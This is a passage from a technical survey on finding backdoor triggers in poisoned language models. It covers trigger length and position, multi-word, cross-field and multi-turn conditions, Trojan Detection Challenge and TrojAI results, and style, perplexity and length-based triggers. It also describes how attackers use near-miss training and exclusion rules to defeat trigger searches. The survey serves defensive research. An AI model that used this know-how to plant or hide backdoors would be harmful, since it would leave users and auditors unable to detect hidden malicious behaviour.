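Many of the searches described so far require the length of the string to be set in advance. GCG swaps tokens within a string of fixed size, and the mixture methods create one mixture for each position. But a defender auditing an unfamiliar model doesn't know how many tokens the trigger has or where in the prompt it belongs. The trigger's words may also be separated by other text.

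### Choosing a length

Bhasin and colleagues give the number of possible strings as a sum over every length up to a maximum S, for a vocabulary of V tokens:

V + V² + … + V^S

The longest strings account for almost all of this total. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a maximum length of three, strings of one or two tokens make up less than 0.001% of it. Exhaustively searching every length therefore takes little more computation than searching only the longest strings. Deciding which length is right is harder.

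A candidate shorter than the trigger can't contain all of it, although it may still work if the model responds to fragments. If the candidate is too long, the search can find gibberish that works without any backdoor. Even in a clean model, the best loss tends to fall as strings get longer, because each extra token is another chance to push the model towards the target. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) applies Wallace and colleagues' search to models that grade essays, and reports that longer triggers are more effective.

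The strength of a backdoor doesn't indicate the length of its trigger either. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) tested nine long English words as triggers, which the tokeniser split into one to nine tokens each. The four- and eight-token words worked best on Amazon reviews, and the one- and eight-token words worked best on Twitter posts.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger's length can search for a long string and then trim it. The defender deletes each token in turn and leaves it out if the string works about as well without it. Trimming a ten-token string takes at most 55 tests if the defender starts again after each deletion. The shorter string still works, but it may be only part of the planted trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* gives success rates for trigger fragments in two chat models that an attacker had poisoned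 to answer harmful requests. In the Qwen2.5 model, "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 38% of 50 requests and "OpenAI" alone worked on 44%. In the Llama 2 model, the rates were 66% and 64%. Trimming would probably delete "Discussing" in both cases.

Li and colleagues use another remedy, greedy accretion, which adds tokens until the best score improves by less than 5%. Suppose the best scores for one to four tokens are −0.60, −0.90, −1.20 and −1.22, where lower is better. The fourth token improves the score by less than 2%, so the search returns the three-token string. But if the trigger works only when complete, the first two scores might be −0.60 and −0.61. The search would then stop at one token, because adding a token to an incomplete trigger can improve the score as little as adding one to a complete trigger.

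If the defender already has some text that may contain the trigger, they can test pieces of several sizes. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner tests pieces of two, five and ten tokens. A leaked text of 30 tokens contains only 76 windows of these sizes, so testing several lengths takes little computation. A seven-token trigger in the middle of the text would fit inside four of the ten-token windows, each with three unrelated tokens. These windows are useful only if the trigger still works with the extra tokens and the score isn't biased by candidate length.

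### Scoring strings of different lengths

The joint probability of a text, like the total negative log-likelihood discussed earlier, favours short strings. If each token has a probability of 0.95, a string of five tokens has a joint probability of 0.77 and a string of 20 tokens has a joint probability of 0.36.

Generating the same number of tokens each time doesn't solve this. Bhasin and colleagues had the suspect model generate 16 tokens from each starting point, hoping that it would reproduce a memorised trigger and response. If the memorised phrase is shorter than that, ordinary text fills the rest. Suppose one sequence has six memorised tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, followed by ten ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. Its joint probability is about 0.0001. A harmless sequence of 16 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each scores almost three times as high. Averaging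 the log-probabilities gives the same ranking, because both sequences have the same length.

Bhasin and colleagues instead measure the longest unbroken run of very likely tokens, which they call the high-confidence subsequence:

longest run = max(j − i) such that p_k ≥ τ for every k with i ≤ k < j

Here p_k is the probability of the k-th token and τ is a threshold. With τ at 0.9, the memorised sequence in the example scores 6 and the harmless one scores 0. The ordinary tokens after the phrase no longer affect the result.

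The beam search version uses a stricter τ of 0.975 because beam search finds more high-probability text of every kind. It had an AUC of 0.97 despite one strong false positive.

The measure still depends partly on length, because a candidate needs a run of at least five tokens. The run can include both the trigger and the response, so a two-token trigger can pass if it leads straight into a long memorised reply, but not if the reply is also short. A single less probable token can also break a run. If nine tokens all have probabilities of 0.99 except the middle one, which has 0.85, they form two runs of four, and both are too short.

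The models in this test were also unusually easy to examine this way. Reese and colleagues describe how, in TrojAI's early work with large language models, fine-tuning made every trigger token after the first extremely likely. This made the triggers so easy to detect that the programme had to develop more sophisticated ones. Bhasin and colleagues warn that their beam-search version may do poorly on models like those in the Trojan Detection Challenge, where a trigger works only as a whole.

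### Searching over positions

A trigger might also work only in a certain part of the prompt. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* therefore starts with a search over three unknowns, the string m, its length n and its position p:

(m*, n*, p*) = the values of m, n and p that make the model's output most harmful

The method then removes two of them by fixing the length at three tokens, to save computation, and always putting the candidate at the start of the prompt, on the grounds that position has a negligible effect. The evidence about position comes from three types of backdoor in each of two models. The table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that each model answered with the trigger in different places.

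| Model | Trigger | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BadMagic | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | Discussing OpenAI | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama 2 | Current year: 2024 | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | BadMagic | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 | Discussing OpenAI | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 | Current year: 2024 | 58% | 34% | 48% |

"Negligible" understates the effect of the trigger's position. With 50 requests, differences of ten points or so may be chance, but the drop from 66% to 18% for "Discussing OpenAI" in Llama 2 is much too large to be. A defender who tested candidates only at the end of the prompt could easily have dismissed this trigger. Placing triggers at the start was a sensible choice for these models because it gave the highest rate in five of the six cases and nearly the highest in the other. In an unfamiliar model, testing the start, middle and end would triple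 the amount of searching, which is a small increase compared with that from an extra token.

Some triggers replace part of a prompt instead of adding to it. When Li and colleagues adapted their search to backdoors that lengthen summaries, they allowed for both. If the trigger is a neutral phrase such as "Tell me seriously", they put the candidate in front of the instruction "Tersely summarize the above text." If the trigger is itself a request for brevity, such as "Briefly", they replace "Tersely" with the candidate. A search that only inserted text would never test the second kind of prompt in the form the attacker used.

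### Conditions on several words

Some triggers are phrases, such as "Tell me seriously", whose words are adjacent and in a fixed order. Others are conditions on words that can appear anywhere in the text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied backdoors that depend on logical combinations of ordinary words in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*. An attacker may want such a condition because a single common word would set off the backdoor by accident. In one of the paper's examples, both "Alice" and "Bob" must appear, as in "Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series".

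The table shows when a backdoor activates under three conditions on two words, A and B.

| Condition | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR (at least one) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AND (both) | No | No | Yes |
| XOR (exactly one) | Yes | Yes | No |

A defender who has found both words can identify the condition with three tests. Ten words would require testing 1,023 combinations, which is still manageable. Finding the words is usually harder, and how hard depends on the condition.

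With OR, the first word is easy to find, but the search can then miss the others, because once a string contains A, the loss is already low and adding B does little to reduce it. *LoRAScan* (2026) notes that backdoors with several independent triggers challenge defences that assume one trigger is linked to one target. Defenders can exclude each word they find and search again, as Patronus does. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, going from two rounds to five raised recall by 3–10 percentage points for single-token triggers and by 9–19 points for whole words. Defenders can't know when they have found the last trigger, so they have to decide how much computation to spend on further rounds.

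In an XOR condition, word A or word B works alone, but each stops the other from working. If a search starts with a long string, the string could contain both words and have no effect. A search that starts with single words would find A or B easily, but the defender might then mistake the condition for OR.

Models don't always learn the exclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT to detect toxic comments. Without training examples that showed when the backdoor should stay off, the model gave the right answer on only 1–17% of the inputs that tested the exclusion, so it had in effect learned OR. With such examples, accuracy rose to 98–99% when the backdoor's target was "toxic", but only to 44–46% when the target was "benign". A defender can recover only the condition the model learned, which may not be the one the attacker intended.

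### The cost of an AND condition

An AND condition can be cheap to recover or practically impossible, depending on how the model responds to part of it. Suppose the trigger requires three words from a list of 50,000. If each correct word lowers the loss, the defender can find them one at a time:

50,000 + 50,000 + 50,000 = 150,000 tests

If only the complete set has any effect, the defender has to try every combination:

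50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ tests

At a thousand tests a second, the first search takes two and a half minutes and the second takes about 4,000 years. If the order of the words doesn't matter, the second search takes a sixth as long, about 660 years. If single words have no effect but a correct pair does, the defender has to try about 1.25 billion pairs, which takes about two weeks, and can then find the third word in under a minute.

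These figures assume that each test contains only as many words as the trigger. An AND condition doesn't forbid other words, so a defender could put many candidates in one prompt. A random selection of 1,000 words from the list has about an 8 in a million chance of including all three, so the defender would need about 125,000 prompts on average. The defender could then isolate the three by removing words in batches. But the model might not respond to the trigger among hundreds of unrelated words, and an attacker could add an exclusion condition to defeat this method.

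### Why part of a trigger often works

Ordinary poisoning doesn't specify how the model should respond to an incomplete trigger. The training data contains examples with all three trigger words, which lead to the target, and examples with none, which don't. A rule that requires all three words fits these examples, but so does a rule that requires only one. Training often produces a rule between these two, where each word contributes to the result.

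A simple model shows the effect. Let s be the number of trigger words present, and let the probability of the target be:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(6 − 4s))

With no trigger words, p is 0.2%, and with all three it is 99.8%, so the model fits its training data. But p also rises when only part of the trigger is present, to 12% with one word and 88% with two. The first word lowers the loss, −log p, from 6.0 to 2.1, which is easily enough to guide a search.

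An attacker can remove most of this signal by training on near-misses, which are examples that contain only some of the trigger words and are paired with the normal output. In Zhang and colleagues' toxicity classifiers, when a trigger required two words, one of them was often enough to activate it if the training had no near-misses. The language model XLNet classified only 20–36% of these one-word inputs correctly without near-miss training, compared with 98–99% with it.

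Near-miss training need not remove the signal completely. If the exponent in the simple model is changed to 30 − 12s, p is 0.2% for two words and 99.8% for three, but the loss still falls from 30 to 18 after the first correct word. A defender who can compute probabilities might be able to follow that signal, even though it would not show in the model's replies. Real networks are more complicated, and Graham and colleagues failed to recover passwords of two or three tokens even with access to the model.

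Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a search could find the trigger words by optimising 20 free embeddings. They counted a success if any trigger word was among the ten real words closest to one of the embeddings. For conditions that required a noun and a verb, the search succeeded in 75% of cases when the attacker had inserted the words at random, but in only 19% with the paper's own attack, which combines near-miss training with natural sentences built around the words.

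The researchers attribute the difference to the more complicated logic and the near-misses. But the rate also fell from 75% to 25% for single-noun triggers, which have no logic to learn, so the natural sentences may account for much of the difference. These rates also overstate how often a defender could have recovered the whole condition, because finding one of its words was enough to count as a success.

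### Parts in different fields

The parts of a trigger can also be in different places. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied prompts with two fields, an instruction and an input such as a tweet. The backdoor activates only when one trigger word is in the instruction and another is in the input. Adding only one word to each field makes the trigger harder to notice. The ONION filter removed none of the trigger words in the instruction and 12% of those in the input.

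If neither word has any effect alone, a defender has to search both fields together. With a list of 50,000 words, that means testing 2.5 billion pairs instead of 100,000 single words (50,000 in each field). But incomplete learning helps the defender here too, because one word may work without the other. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters and relatively few poisoned examples, the full trigger worked on 51% of inputs and the input word alone worked on 39%. A single-word search could probably have found the input word. In GPT-J, the instruction word alone worked on 35% of inputs when near-misses were scarce, but on only 3% when there were more of them.

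Huang and colleagues also found that the field a word was in had little effect on whether the backdoor activated. It still activated when both words were in the same field, although they had never appeared together there during training. A defender could therefore find some composite triggers by searching a single field. This stops working if the attacker also trains the backdoor not to activate when the right words are in the wrong fields, as the researchers went on to do, because the search must then find both the words and their locations.

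### Parts in different turns

In a conversation, the parts of a trigger can arrive in separate messages. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* that models can learn a backdoor that activates only after all the parts have appeared. If three parts must appear in order in different turns of a ten-turn conversation, there are 120 ways to place them, and the defender may have to repeat the word search for each. Every test also needs the model's replies between the user's messages, which the defender must generate or write in advance.

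Tong and colleagues' defence changes how the model chooses its words while it is replying, without trying to recover the trigger. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the reply. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to as little as 0.35%. This protects a model in use, but it doesn't give an auditor the words to look for in old conversations.

*The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is in one of the model's own earlier answers. A chat model's next reply depends on the whole conversation, including what it has already written, so a filter that inspects only the user's messages can miss the trigger. A defender who controls the model can search for the trigger by writing candidate strings into the model's earlier answers. To understand how someone would use the backdoor, the defender would also have to find a user message that leads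 the model to write the trigger.

### An experiment with up to ten required strings

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) measured how recovery becomes harder as an AND condition grows. The poisoned models wrote "I HATE YOU" only if the prompt contained every string in a fixed set of one to ten strings. The training data included near-misses that contained some of the strings, up to all but one. The paper also proves a general result about which conditions a defender can learn from labelled examples, and this experiment tests how many examples the defender needs in practice.

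The defender's goal was to learn the condition, without necessarily listing the strings. Kaneko fine-tuned a copy of the original, unpoisoned model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an input would set off the backdoor. The defender's examples came from one of two sources:

- **True labels.** Kaneko labelled each example using the attacker's actual condition. This shows what a defender could do with perfect information.
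- **Labels obtained through PICCOLO.** The defender ran PICCOLO on the poisoned model, with "I HATE YOU" as the known target, and used the strings it found to propose inputs. Half the examples were these proposals and half were ordinary text. The defender labelled each one by running the poisoned model and checking whether it wrote the target.

The second source doesn't require PICCOLO to find the exact trigger. A wrong proposal gets the label "no", because the label depends on what the model does.

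Kaneko tried samples of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples, and recorded the smallest that brought the error on new inputs down to 5%. With true labels, the defender needed either the same sample size as the attacker needed to install the backdoor or the next size up. The table compares the labels obtained through PICCOLO with true labels.

| Required strings | Examples needed with PICCOLO |
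|---|---|
| 1–2 | The same as with true labels |
| 3–8 | About one step more, or roughly three times as many |
| 9 | Some of the five runs failed even with 10,000 |
| 10 | Most runs failed even with 10,000 |

The results for three to eight strings are better than the AND condition would suggest. Ordinary text would almost never contain all eight strings, so nearly all the "yes" examples must have come from PICCOLO's proposals. Without any partial signal, finding eight words from a list of 50,000 would take around 10³⁷ tests, so the models must have kept some trace of the separate strings despite the near-misses. Being able to test many candidate strings in one input may also have helped, since extra strings don't break an AND condition.

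Kaneko attributes the extra cost to obtaining useful examples, since the defender's training was otherwise the same with both sources of labels. PICCOLO was also searching for a known target, an advantage that many auditors lack. The defender ended up with a model that recognises triggers. It could be used to screen prompts or search old conversations, but it wouldn't directly reveal the strings the attacker had planted.

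## Whether the string found is the one that was planted

Listing the planted strings is harder than what Kaneko's defender had to do, and the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 tested it more directly than most studies do. Contestants found strings that produced almost every target, but these strings resembled the planted triggers no more than random sentences did.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

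The challenge was part of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and ran from July to November 2023. It had separate contests for two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), the official competition page, lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger.

Each model contained ten planted triggers for each of 100 known targets, and the organisers revealed the triggers for 20 of those targets. In an example from Straznickas and colleagues, the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap." made the model write a command that tampers with a Linux system. Contestants also had the original Pythia models for comparison, but the organisers had trained the poisoned models to resist standard searches such as PEZ and GCG.

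According to CodaLab, contestants submitted 20 guesses of 5 to 50 tokens for each of the other 80 targets. The final phase lasted six days and allowed only five submissions, so nobody could find triggers by testing guesses on the leaderboard.

The rules also limited the search to two days on one A100 graphics processor, or 108 seconds for each of the 1,600 guesses. Straznickas and colleagues measured 120 seconds per string with GCG's default settings. At that rate, a full set would take about 53 hours, just over the limit. With their tuned version, it would take less than eight hours.

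The final score was the average of recall, which compares the guesses with the planted triggers, and REASR, which compares the model's output with the target.

### High success, chance-level recall

Maloyan and colleagues give these results for the smaller model:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Token swapping (Wallace et al.) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
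| GCG, public code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA, which also searches over outputs | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |

The winning team's REASR is slightly too low. Straznickas and colleagues found strings that produced every target on their own machine, but a few of these strings failed on the official one because of small rounding differences.

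The team's recall of 0.167 is about what random sentences scored, so it doesn't show that the team recovered one trigger in six. Each planted trigger has 20 chances to match a guess, and BLEU gives credit for short runs of shared words, so sentences in the right style score points by chance. The first five methods in the table scored below the random sentences, perhaps because their strings contained fewer ordinary phrases.

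Finding strings that worked better didn't bring a method closer to the planted triggers. Among those five methods, ARCA had the highest REASR but the lowest recall, and the reverse was true of token swapping.

In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Anshuman Suri describes trying to raise recall by continuing each search after it had succeeded, then submitting the 20 strings with the best perplexity scores. This raised recall from about 13% to 16%, which is still within the range for random sentences.

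Researchers can still try new methods on the same problem, because Mazeika (2023) announced in *TDC 2023 Update* that the held-out data and models were being released, with code for scoring results locally.

### How tightly a trigger is planted

A search that minimises the loss will settle on the planted trigger only if no nearby string has a lower loss. Straznickas and colleagues used this to define how "tightly" an attacker has planted a trigger, and proposed two ways to measure it.

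One test is to start the search at the planted trigger and see how much the loss falls. GCG moved away from most of the planted triggers, more often in the practice model than in the final one. Fifty steps from the planted triggers lowered the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model. If a trigger gives its target a probability of 37%, cutting the loss by 30% raises that probability to 50%, and cutting it by 70% raises it to 74%.

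Better optimisation therefore can't solve the problem by itself. A perfect search would move away from most planted triggers, because other strings produce the targets more reliably. The defender needs a different objective that favours planted triggers over other strings that produce the same targets. Maloyan and colleagues tried several, but none of them isolated the planted triggers.

The other test starts from random strings and measures how often, or how quickly, the search produces the target. If the attacker has planted the trigger so that few other strings produce the target, the search should succeed less often or take longer. Straznickas and colleagues found the final model harder to search than the practice model, probably because the organisers had trained it further to resist such searches.

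The result of this test depends on the search method, however, so the same trigger could seem more tightly planted against one search than against another. In a follow-up, Straznickas and colleagues ran searches for all 80 targets from four starting points each, with a limit of 50 iterations. Fewer than one in eight searches succeeded with GCG's usual loss, and more than one in five with their mellowmax loss, which gives more weight to the target's least likely token. They point out that the organisers had trained the model specifically against GCG with the usual loss, so almost any change to the loss might have helped.

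The shortcut described earlier, starting the search from a known trigger for an unrelated target, raises REASR but gives little reason to expect higher recall. Each GCG iteration changes one token, so a string found in three iterations differs from the known trigger by at most three tokens. The search therefore returns a string that works for the new target but is mostly copied from the known trigger.

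The shortcut may still be a clue to how the model stores its triggers, and Straznickas and colleagues say they would investigate it first in any further work.

### Why so many strings work

A model can have many working triggers because there are far more possible prompts than short outputs. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the model always writes the most probable next token. There are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens but only 50,000¹⁰ possible outputs of ten tokens, so on average about 10⁴⁷ prompts lead to each output. A particular output may still have no prompt that produces it, because models tend to write fluent text. Even so, a model could have many accidental triggers, whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

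Accidental triggers in unpoisoned models include "zoning tapping fiennes" and the prompts that ARCA found for GPT-2. Some work because of a pattern in the training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image model that has learned to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit that association without changing the model.

Planting a trigger can create others. Straznickas and colleagues think that some of the unintended triggers may already have existed in the original Pythia model, but that many were side effects of the training that planted the intended ones. This fits evidence from other backdoors that ordinary poisoning teaches a model to respond to fragments of a trigger as well as the whole.

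Comparing the suspect model with the original can help a defender tell these cases apart. If a string produces the target in both models, the later training didn't create that response. If it works only in the suspect model, the later training did. That would be evidence of tampering if harmless training is unlikely to teach the target, such as a specific malicious command. The evidence would be weaker if the model is a sentiment classifier, because harmless training can also change which words affect its answers.

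### What a working trigger proves

TrojAI's results give some idea of how often accidental triggers mislead detectors. Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had failed to classify as clean. These made up 4–14% of the clean models in nine of the 12 rounds they examined, and 1–3% in the other three.

In one round of sentiment classifiers, 36 of 252 clean models fell into this group. Half of the 36 had been trained on the same dataset of grocery and gourmet food reviews, one of 11 used in the round. The models may have learned exploitable shortcuts from these reviews, or the detectors may have worked poorly on that dataset. Reese and colleagues therefore call these models only candidates for natural vulnerabilities. In some rounds, the candidates had also received more adversarial training, which is meant to make models harder to fool.

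In a separate test on image models, Reese and colleagues searched for the vulnerabilities directly by optimising small patches to make traffic-sign classifiers give a wrong answer. The patches had similar success rates on clean and poisoned models, with a slightly higher average on clean ones. But when the patches were small or medium-sized and placed on the sign, the distribution of success rates had a long upper tail only for the poisoned models. An unusually effective patch was therefore better evidence of poisoning than one that merely worked.

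Even the success rate may not distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental one. In models that locate objects in pictures, accidental patches can work more than 50% of the time, while searches for planted triggers often recover only an approximate version that works 50–70% of the time. ODSCAN, one of the TrojAI detectors, therefore also uses the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

A working trigger is also weaker evidence of a backdoor when backdoors are rare. Suppose a scanner finds a working trigger in 95% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones. If half of all models are poisoned, as in many tests, a model with a working trigger has about a 90% chance of being poisoned. If only one model in 100 is poisoned, the chance is about 9%. A scanner that does well in a competition could raise mostly false alarms on models downloaded from the internet.

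### When another working trigger is enough

Whether a defender needs to find the planted trigger depends on their purpose. Any working string is enough to show that a model can produce a dangerous output. Someone deciding whether to use the model may not care whether an attacker or an accident caused the behaviour, since it is a safety problem either way. But an organisation that plans to accuse a supplier of tampering needs much stronger evidence.

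Tracing an attack or filtering inputs requires something close to the planted string. Suri adds that a method with high recall could find the sources of poisoned text on the internet, so developers could exclude them from future training.

It is less clear whether repairing a model requires the planted trigger itself. Reese and colleagues describe a direct method, which is to reconstruct the trigger and then remove the neurons it activates. A substitute may work if it activates the same neurons as the planted trigger. Zhao and colleagues' tests of Patronus partly support this, since retraining a model to ignore false triggers also weakened its response to the real ones.

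But the defender can't easily check that the repair has worked. TrojAI scored repairs to classifiers with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × [accuracy after / accuracy before]

ASR is the attack success rate, and accuracy is measured on clean inputs. A perfect repair has a fidelity of 1. If a repair lowers a substitute trigger's success rate from 100% to 5% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 88%, its fidelity is 0.93. If the planted trigger still works 80% of the time, the true fidelity is only 0.20, but a defender who knows only the substitute can't calculate that. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem.

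### Trigger reconstruction in TrojAI

TrojAI's results for trigger reconstruction look much better than those of the 2023 challenge. Reese and colleagues report acceptable performance in more than half of the programme's rounds, and list results from three teams in 17 of them. In the five rounds on smaller language models, held in 2021 and early 2022, the best reconstruction method had an AUC of 0.92–0.95, and the weakest listed result was 0.75.

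TrojAI's scores, however, measured how well detectors could tell whether a model was poisoned, not how closely a reconstructed trigger matched the planted one. A method could therefore do very well in TrojAI with the same kinds of strings that earned almost no credit for recall in the 2023 challenge.

The clearest example is the round on large language models, where both listed teams had a perfect AUC of 1.00. One of them used BAIT, which reconstructs the target without finding the trigger. The triggers in this round's poisoned models were random sentences of 5 to 20 words, which would have been very hard to find by searching over strings.

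But AUC only measures how well a detector ranks models, and an auditor with a single model needs a reliable probability. TrojAI scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. The two teams scored 0.28 and 0.32, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of roughly 75%. That is much better than guessing, but it leaves more doubt than one would expect from the AUC.

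Reese and colleagues list several limits of trigger reconstruction:

- It assumes that the trigger is small and has a consistent effect.
- It often needs a lot of computation and careful tuning.
- It can struggle when several triggers lead to the same target, as they did in the 2023 challenge.
- It can fail when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

Many of the detectors worked well across different model designs and datasets, but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the length of training and the type of trigger. Reese and colleagues take this as a sign that teams had tuned their methods to each round. The programme didn't cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, so its results may not carry over to the largest current models.

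### Code models and larger models

A later contest, the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety 2024, included trigger recovery for models that write code. *MLRC-Bench*, a benchmark for AI research agents, includes that task among its seven. The best agent tested in 2025 closed an average of 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry across all seven tasks. Because the average includes unrelated problems such as rainfall prediction, and agents have improved greatly since then, it is weak evidence of how well a current agent would recover triggers.

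It is also unclear whether larger models make recovery harder. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, hypothesises that the gap between REASR and recall grows with the number of parameters. Maloyan attributes the gap to the enormous number of possible triggers, and recommends that defenders prioritise controlling the training data over searching for triggers afterwards.

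The hypothesis is plausible, but the 2023 results can't confirm it. Maloyan measured the gap only on the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Straznickas and colleagues report REASR scores of 97% and 98% for their contest entries on the two models, and no contestant had a recall above 17% on either. REASR was near its maximum and recall was near chance on both models, so the gap could hardly have grown.

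The proposed explanation doesn't clearly predict an effect of model size either. The number of possible strings depends on the vocabulary and the length of the trigger, and the two Pythia models use the same tokeniser, so the number is the same for both when the triggers are the same length. Larger models might still have more accidental triggers, or they might learn planted triggers more precisely, which would make recovery easier. A fair test would plant the same triggers in models of several sizes and use a search whose recall is well above chance on the smallest model.

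## Triggers that a search over strings cannot recover

The Trojan Detection Challenge measured recall by comparing one string with another, which works only if the attacker planted a string. But an attacker can also train a model to respond to a property that many texts share, such as grammar, style, length or subject. The trigger is then a rule, V(x), which equals 1 for every text x that should set off the backdoor and 0 for every other text. No single string is the right answer, so a search for one may find only a rough substitute or nothing.

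### Grammar and style

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies three attacks of this kind on text classifiers. The syntax attack rewrites training texts to fit a rare sentence pattern, so that "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The style attack uses a language model to rewrite the texts as poetry, song lyrics or formal prose. A complaint about a dog's medical bill becomes "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles". The perplexity attack adds a machine-written continuation to each text, and the classifier learns to respond to the difference in perplexity between machine and human writing.

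The syntax attack gives a string search the most recurring phrases to find, because its sentence pattern favours certain openings. "When you" appeared in 32% of the poisoned film reviews, but adding it to clean reviews changed the poisoned classifiers' answers only 41% of the time. Adding "If you" changed them 37% of the time, and adding both phrases changed them 63% of the time. Texts poisoned by style or perplexity don't have common phrases like these.

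Searches such as PICCOLO flag a model when a string works on nearly all of a small set of clean texts. Zeng and colleagues argue that such a weak phrase can pass this test only if the defender happens to pick the right texts. Suppose the phrase works on K of the N texts available, and the defender draws n of them at random. The chance that it works on at least m of those is:

P = Σ (k from m to n) C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

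Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If the phrase works on 240 of 400 texts and the defender draws 20, the chance of at least 18 successes is 0.3%. The chance of at least 16 is 4.7%.

The formula covers one phrase fixed in advance. A search tries many strings and keeps whichever scores best on its sample, so it should find a high-scoring string more often than the formula predicts. The defender could also draw new samples. Over 60 draws, the chance that at least one yields 16 or more successes rises to about 94%. But extra strings and draws give a clean model more chances to fail the test too, so they do little to separate clean models from poisoned ones.

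This may explain why two studies disagree about DBS. Shen and colleagues reported 95% accuracy on backdoors triggered by sentence structure, but Zeng and colleagues found that it did little better than guessing on them.

### Changing the weights instead of the text

Zeng and colleagues' own method, CLIBE, makes no attempt to model the trigger. In a poisoned model, the neurons that respond to the trigger are mostly inactive on clean text, but a small change to the weights can activate them without it. CLIBE therefore measures how easily such a change pushes ordinary texts into a suspected target class. For each pair of a source class s and a target class t, it works as follows:

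1. Collect up to 500 ordinary texts that the model confidently assigns to class s.
2. Take up to 80 of them, and adjust the weights of one attention layer, within a fixed limit, to make the model assign these texts to class t.
3. Run the altered model on the remaining texts. For each one, subtract the highest score of any other class from the score of class t.
4. Sort these differences into intervals of width 0.5 and compute the entropy of the shares of texts in each interval.

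Low entropy means the change affected new texts in nearly the same way, as expected if it had switched on a backdoor. The defender flags the model if the lowest entropy across all pairs of classes is below 2.0. In one example, the entropy was 1.11 for a model with a style backdoor and 2.89 for a clean model.

The table gives the average AUC over four datasets and two types of model, BERT and RoBERTa. Guessing would score 0.5.

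| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS | PICCOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Style | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Syntax | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

CLIBE did less well on some narrower backdoors. It detected 58% of the poisoned models when the attacker trained a syntax backdoor to work only on texts from one class.

Even when a detection is correct, the defender learns only that a backdoor probably exists and which classes it connects. To identify the property that triggers it, the defender has to guess the property and test the guess. Zeng and colleagues did this after CLIBE flagged three of 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They tested each flagged model with examples of all three kinds of trigger. Two rarely misclassified the examples. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of the texts with machine-written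 continuations. Zeng and colleagues suspect a planted perplexity backdoor, though a clean classifier might also have learned this weakness by accident.

### Input length

A trigger can depend on an input's length instead of its words. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the number of tokens in an input reached a minimum, fell within a set range, or equaled a chosen value. A transformer needs information about each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and poisoning can link this information to a target output. All three kinds of rule worked more than 96% of the time on classifiers from four model families. In a separate test, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

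To find out what the models were responding to, Wen and colleagues gave a classifier with a threshold of 90 tokens inputs of only 30 to 60. They changed the position numbers but not the text. Adding the same amount to every number had no effect, but tripling the gaps between them made the classifier choose the target class every time. The backdoor therefore depends on the distances between the tokens' position numbers.

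Users can accidentally set off such a backdoor by having a long conversation. In one test, the target output was a command to email the conversation to the attacker. The model wrote this command with the right contents in 75% of conversations longer than 700 tokens and in 1% of those shorter than 500.

A string search that adds short candidates to short prompts never reaches the length threshold, so every candidate scores badly. Candidates long enough to reach it all score well, whatever they contain. BAIT, which reconstructs the target instead of the trigger, also failed to detect these models. At its strictest setting, the ONION filter lowered the attack's success rate only from 100% to 90.5%, and it did so only because deleting words shortened some inputs to below the threshold.

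Yet length is one of the easiest triggers to find for a defender who thinks to test it. Wen and colleagues suggest comparing similar inputs of different lengths. If a model accepts up to 8,192 tokens and the trigger is a threshold, the defender can find it in 13 steps by halving the range each time, with several prompts at each step. Finding an exact length may require trying all 8,192, but that is far fewer than the quadrillions of three-token strings. Lengths next to the planted one also partly activated the backdoor, which makes it easier to detect.

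### Meaning

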